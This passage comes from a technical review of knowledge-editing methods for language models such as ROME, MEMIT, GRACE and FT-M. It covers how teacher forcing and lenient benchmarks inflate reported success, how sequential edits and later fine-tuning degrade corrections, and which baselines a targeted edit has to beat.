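These scores are generous, because each question has three wordings and a right answer to any of them counts. A model can also reach the right answer through wrong intermediate steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter measure that also requires every intermediate answer to be right. This measure works only when the model writes out its steps.

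Inserting the fact at another depth helps some questions and hurts others, depending on when the fact is needed, as the routing account predicts. He et al. used ROME to edit GPT-J and had it answer two-hop questions without written reasoning. When the edited fact was needed first, editing layer 5 gave 28.3% accuracy and editing layer 20 gave 3.3%. When it was needed second, layer 5 gave 3.9% and layer 20 gave 10.0%.

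He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers, which raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. I doubt that this shows better reasoning. Accuracy fell to 23.3% when the edited fact was needed first, so the whole gain came from questions that needed it second, where the edited answer is the correct final answer. A model that gives the edited answer to almost everything would do well on these questions. The specificity results suggest that this happened to some extent. After the six-layer edit, the model preferred the original answer for only 17% of similar subjects, compared with 76.3% after editing layer 5 alone. *IFMET*, which *CaKE* (2025) uses as a baseline, also edits both early and late layers to improve multi-hop answers, so it would need the same specificity check.

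Most of this evidence concerns false facts. An edit that gives Prince an invented sibling conflicts with what the model learned about his family, whereas an edit that restores a true fact should agree with it. Corrections may therefore spread to related questions more easily than these benchmarks suggest, but edits that insert true facts can also fail to spread. After ROME and MEMIT inserted every new fact from MQuAKE's real updates into GPT-J, the model answered only 11.3% and 4.8% of the combined questions, respectively, with written reasoning, compared with 46.8% of the original ones before editing. Those facts were new to the model, so it remains unknown how well an edit spreads when the model already stores the true fact but fails to retrieve it.

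### Letting the model write its own answer

Many editing studies test the model with *teacher forcing*, which gives it help that no user could give. The researchers feed it the earlier tokens of the right answer and check only whether it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have started with another name, they replace that name with "Horacio" before testing the rest. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right when the earlier ones are correct. Its token-by-token score would be 90%, but it would produce the whole answer only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time.

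In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this and other shortcuts inflate the results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. QAEdit is therefore the closest of these benchmarks to correcting errors, although they didn't separate retrieval errors from missing facts.

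They tested five methods on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 of the questions, making each edit separately on the original model. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added modules. Reading down the table, each row makes the test one step more realistic:

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
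| Instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| No cut at the right answer's length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The usual test can favour the wrong method. GRACE scored nearly perfectly on it but was useless under realistic conditions, where FT-M, ROME and MEMIT performed similarly to one another.

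For those three methods, the largest drop came from letting the model continue past the length of the right answer. Some of the extra text was false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model answered that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Other outputs repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times. Repetition is a serious fault in a product, but it isn't a failure to retrieve the fact, so researchers measuring recall should report results both with and without cutting the output to the length of the right answer.

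In the study's main result, six methods averaged 38.5% accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with about 96% in the usual test. GRACE and WISE lower that average; the other four methods averaged 52%. ROME scored 69.1% in the full run on Llama-3-8B but 55.6% in the smaller one above, under what appear to be the same conditions. This gap is unexplained, and a random sample of 3,000 questions wouldn't normally differ by that much. The overall drop in accuracy is far larger than this gap, but small differences between methods aren't reliable.

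Longer texts need other measures. CounterFact has a *fluency* score, which falls when a model repeats itself:

$$\text{fluency} = -\sum_k f(k)\,\log_2 f(k)$$

Here $f(k)$ is the frequency of each two- or three-word sequence $k$ in the generated text. A second score, *consistency*, compares the words in that text with those in reference texts about the new answer. The six-layer edits by He and colleagues lowered fluency from 620.9 to 289.8. No score based on a single answer would have shown this damage. Neither score measures whether the text is true, so after a fact is corrected, someone also has to check whether the paragraph that begins by placing the Colosseum in Italy still does so at the end.

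### Many corrections in a row

Engineers find errors over time, so they edit a model repeatedly, and each round of corrections can damage earlier ones. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to each of three models. Under realistic conditions, the models then got an average of 9.3% of the corrected questions right across editing methods. FT-M raised that average from about 3% by scoring 40.5%, but its score on unrelated questions fell to between 0.4% and 20.4%. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but models edited with it got no more than 2.2% of the corrected questions right.

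In a smaller experiment, they used MEMIT to edit Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20 facts. Accuracy on the first batch started high but dropped sharply as later batches were added, and each new batch worked less well than the one before. MEMIT did best when it was given all the facts together. An engineer who can wait is therefore better off correcting a long list at once. This also fits the success of LocFT-BF, which makes repeated passes through the whole list.

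Newer methods do less damage as edits accumulate. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit kept Llama-3-8B-Instruct's performance largely stable on five language-understanding tasks through 30,000 edits, while performance under other methods degraded quickly. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only the embeddings of selected word sequences in a separate memory, and the model kept over 96% of its average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught Qwen3 new facts in five successive batches, with only a modest loss on earlier batches and none on MMLU.

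How well an editing method preserves a model's abilities can vary widely between papers. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), the method MOSE preserved Llama-3-8B's general abilities through a long series of CounterFact edits. In *ManiEdit* (2026), which proposes a competing method, MOSE reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on three language tasks to nearly zero within 500 edits. The results could both be right, because the ManiEdit experiment inserted free text, which is harder than inserting short facts. The three tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score far above zero, and the edited model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

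Studies that measure only the edited facts and their neighbours can miss a collapse in general ability. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method with their published settings. After 1,000 successive edits, three of the five had fallen to chance on MMLU, although the edits still scored 100% and specificity looked good. *MetaKE* (2026) tests MMLU with and without worked examples in the prompt, to separate damage to the model from difficulty with the task format.

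Edits can also cause damage that MMLU doesn't detect. Anand gave models passages that contradicted their stored answers about unedited facts, and measured how strongly they favored the stored answer over the passage's. After 1,000 cautious LoRA edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU accuracy was unchanged to four decimal places, but this preference varied 36% less from fact to fact. Anand interprets this as a loss of the ability to decide which documents to trust. If so, correcting some facts by editing may make a search tool less useful for supplying others.

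### Fine-tuning after the edit

Companies often adapt a model to new tasks after correcting it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested what this does to earlier edits in 254 configurations. They edited 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts, then trained the models on common-sense questions or on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. Besides the overall success rate, they measured the share of successful edits that the later training undid:

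$$\text{edit flip ratio} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}$$

The ratio is useful because fine-tuning sometimes makes failed edits succeed, which can hide losses in the overall rate.

The losses varied widely. In GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits, LoRA training lowered the success rate from 96.6% to 66.5%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 89.4%. In Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, LoRA lowered it from 93.2% to 50.5%, and full fine-tuning lowered it to 24.4%. One row of Llama 2 results is identical for two datasets, probably because of a copying mistake, so the study's averages should be read with some caution.

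When Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers and trained only the others, the model lost more edits than when they trained all the layers. This makes sense if an edit depends on how earlier layers represent the subject and how later layers use the result. A safer approach is to include the corrections in the later training data and test them again afterwards.

Kaplan and colleagues found that training on new facts also damages old ones, so it would help to know whether edits are more fragile than ordinary facts. A corrected retrieval error might survive better than an invented fact because the rest of the model supports it, but these experiments didn't test that.

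### One fact or a whole class of errors

RippleEdits, MQuAKE and QAEdit all supply the fact that each test question depends on, so their results measure how well a method can write a list of facts into a model. Determining whether an edit repaired a step of recall would require testing the model on questions whose facts nobody supplied, which these benchmarks don't do.

To test the edit on held-out errors, researchers would collect retrieval errors of one kind, such as naming the wrong country for a landmark when the model encodes the right one. They would edit the model using 80% of these errors and test it on the rest. No subject should appear in both groups. Many of the held-out errors should also have correct answers that don't appear in the training group, because an edit that only makes the model more likely to answer "Italy" could correct errors about other Italian landmarks without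 improving recall.

The test must also include questions the model already answers correctly, because the edit can spoil those answers and they often outnumber the errors. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 held-out questions right. An edit that corrects 15% of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers fixes 60 and breaks 30, so accuracy rises by only 3 points. Small test sets also make the measured repair rate imprecise. With 100 held-out errors, a measured rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

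Some methods are more likely than others to correct errors they weren't fitted to. ROME ties its change to one subject's key, so there is little reason to expect an edit about the Colosseum to correct errors about another landmark. A steering vector or a trained attention head could, because it acts on many subjects. The best evidence so far is that Lu and colleagues' vectors carried over to new questions and relations. But steering vectors can have the opposite effect on individual questions, so an average improvement isn't enough.

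### What a targeted edit has to beat

A successful edit isn't evidence for targeting until researchers have ruled out simpler explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | The examples and the loss produced the improvement, whichever weights they changed |
| LoRA | Any small update would have limited the damage |
| Equally many random modules | The choice of modules made no difference |
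| The unedited model with time to think | The model could already retrieve the answer |
| Looking the answer up | A correction outside the weights would work as well |

Full fine-tuning, LoRA and edits to random modules should use the same examples and loss as the targeted edit, each with its own tuned learning rate. Researchers should try several random selections, each matching the located modules in type and number. Some should come from similar depths, because outperforming edits to last-layer modules shows only that depth matters. The comparison should also include the fixed early-to-middle MLP suggested earlier, for the same reason.

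*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) made ten successive edits and found that layers chosen from gradients gave overall scores 7.9% higher on average than layers chosen by causal mediation analysis, a family of methods that includes causal tracing. This result favors gradients for choosing a layer, but it doesn't show that they work better than using a default layer.

Researchers also need to compare the methods at settings that spoil the same share of right answers. A higher learning rate or a stronger vector usually corrects more errors but spoils more right answers, so one method can look better only because its setting is more aggressive. Researchers could adjust each method until it keeps, say, 98% of the right answers and then compare how many errors it corrects.

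Thinking and lookup are hard baselines to beat because they don't change the weights. An edit may still be worthwhile if it gives the same answers as thinking but faster, so the comparison should include the number of tokens the model writes.

To evaluate lookup, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, propose asking the same questions with the model's weights alone, with a fixed set of documents and with live search. Even crude forms of lookup have beaten weight edits. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA. Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, keeps the facts in a list, splits each question into steps and checks each step against the list. With GPT-J it answered 38.9% of MQuAKE's questions about false facts, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with written reasoning.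 When the facts for all 3,000 questions were included, MeLLo's accuracy fell to 14.2% because the right fact was harder to find, and MEMIT's fell to 5.4%.
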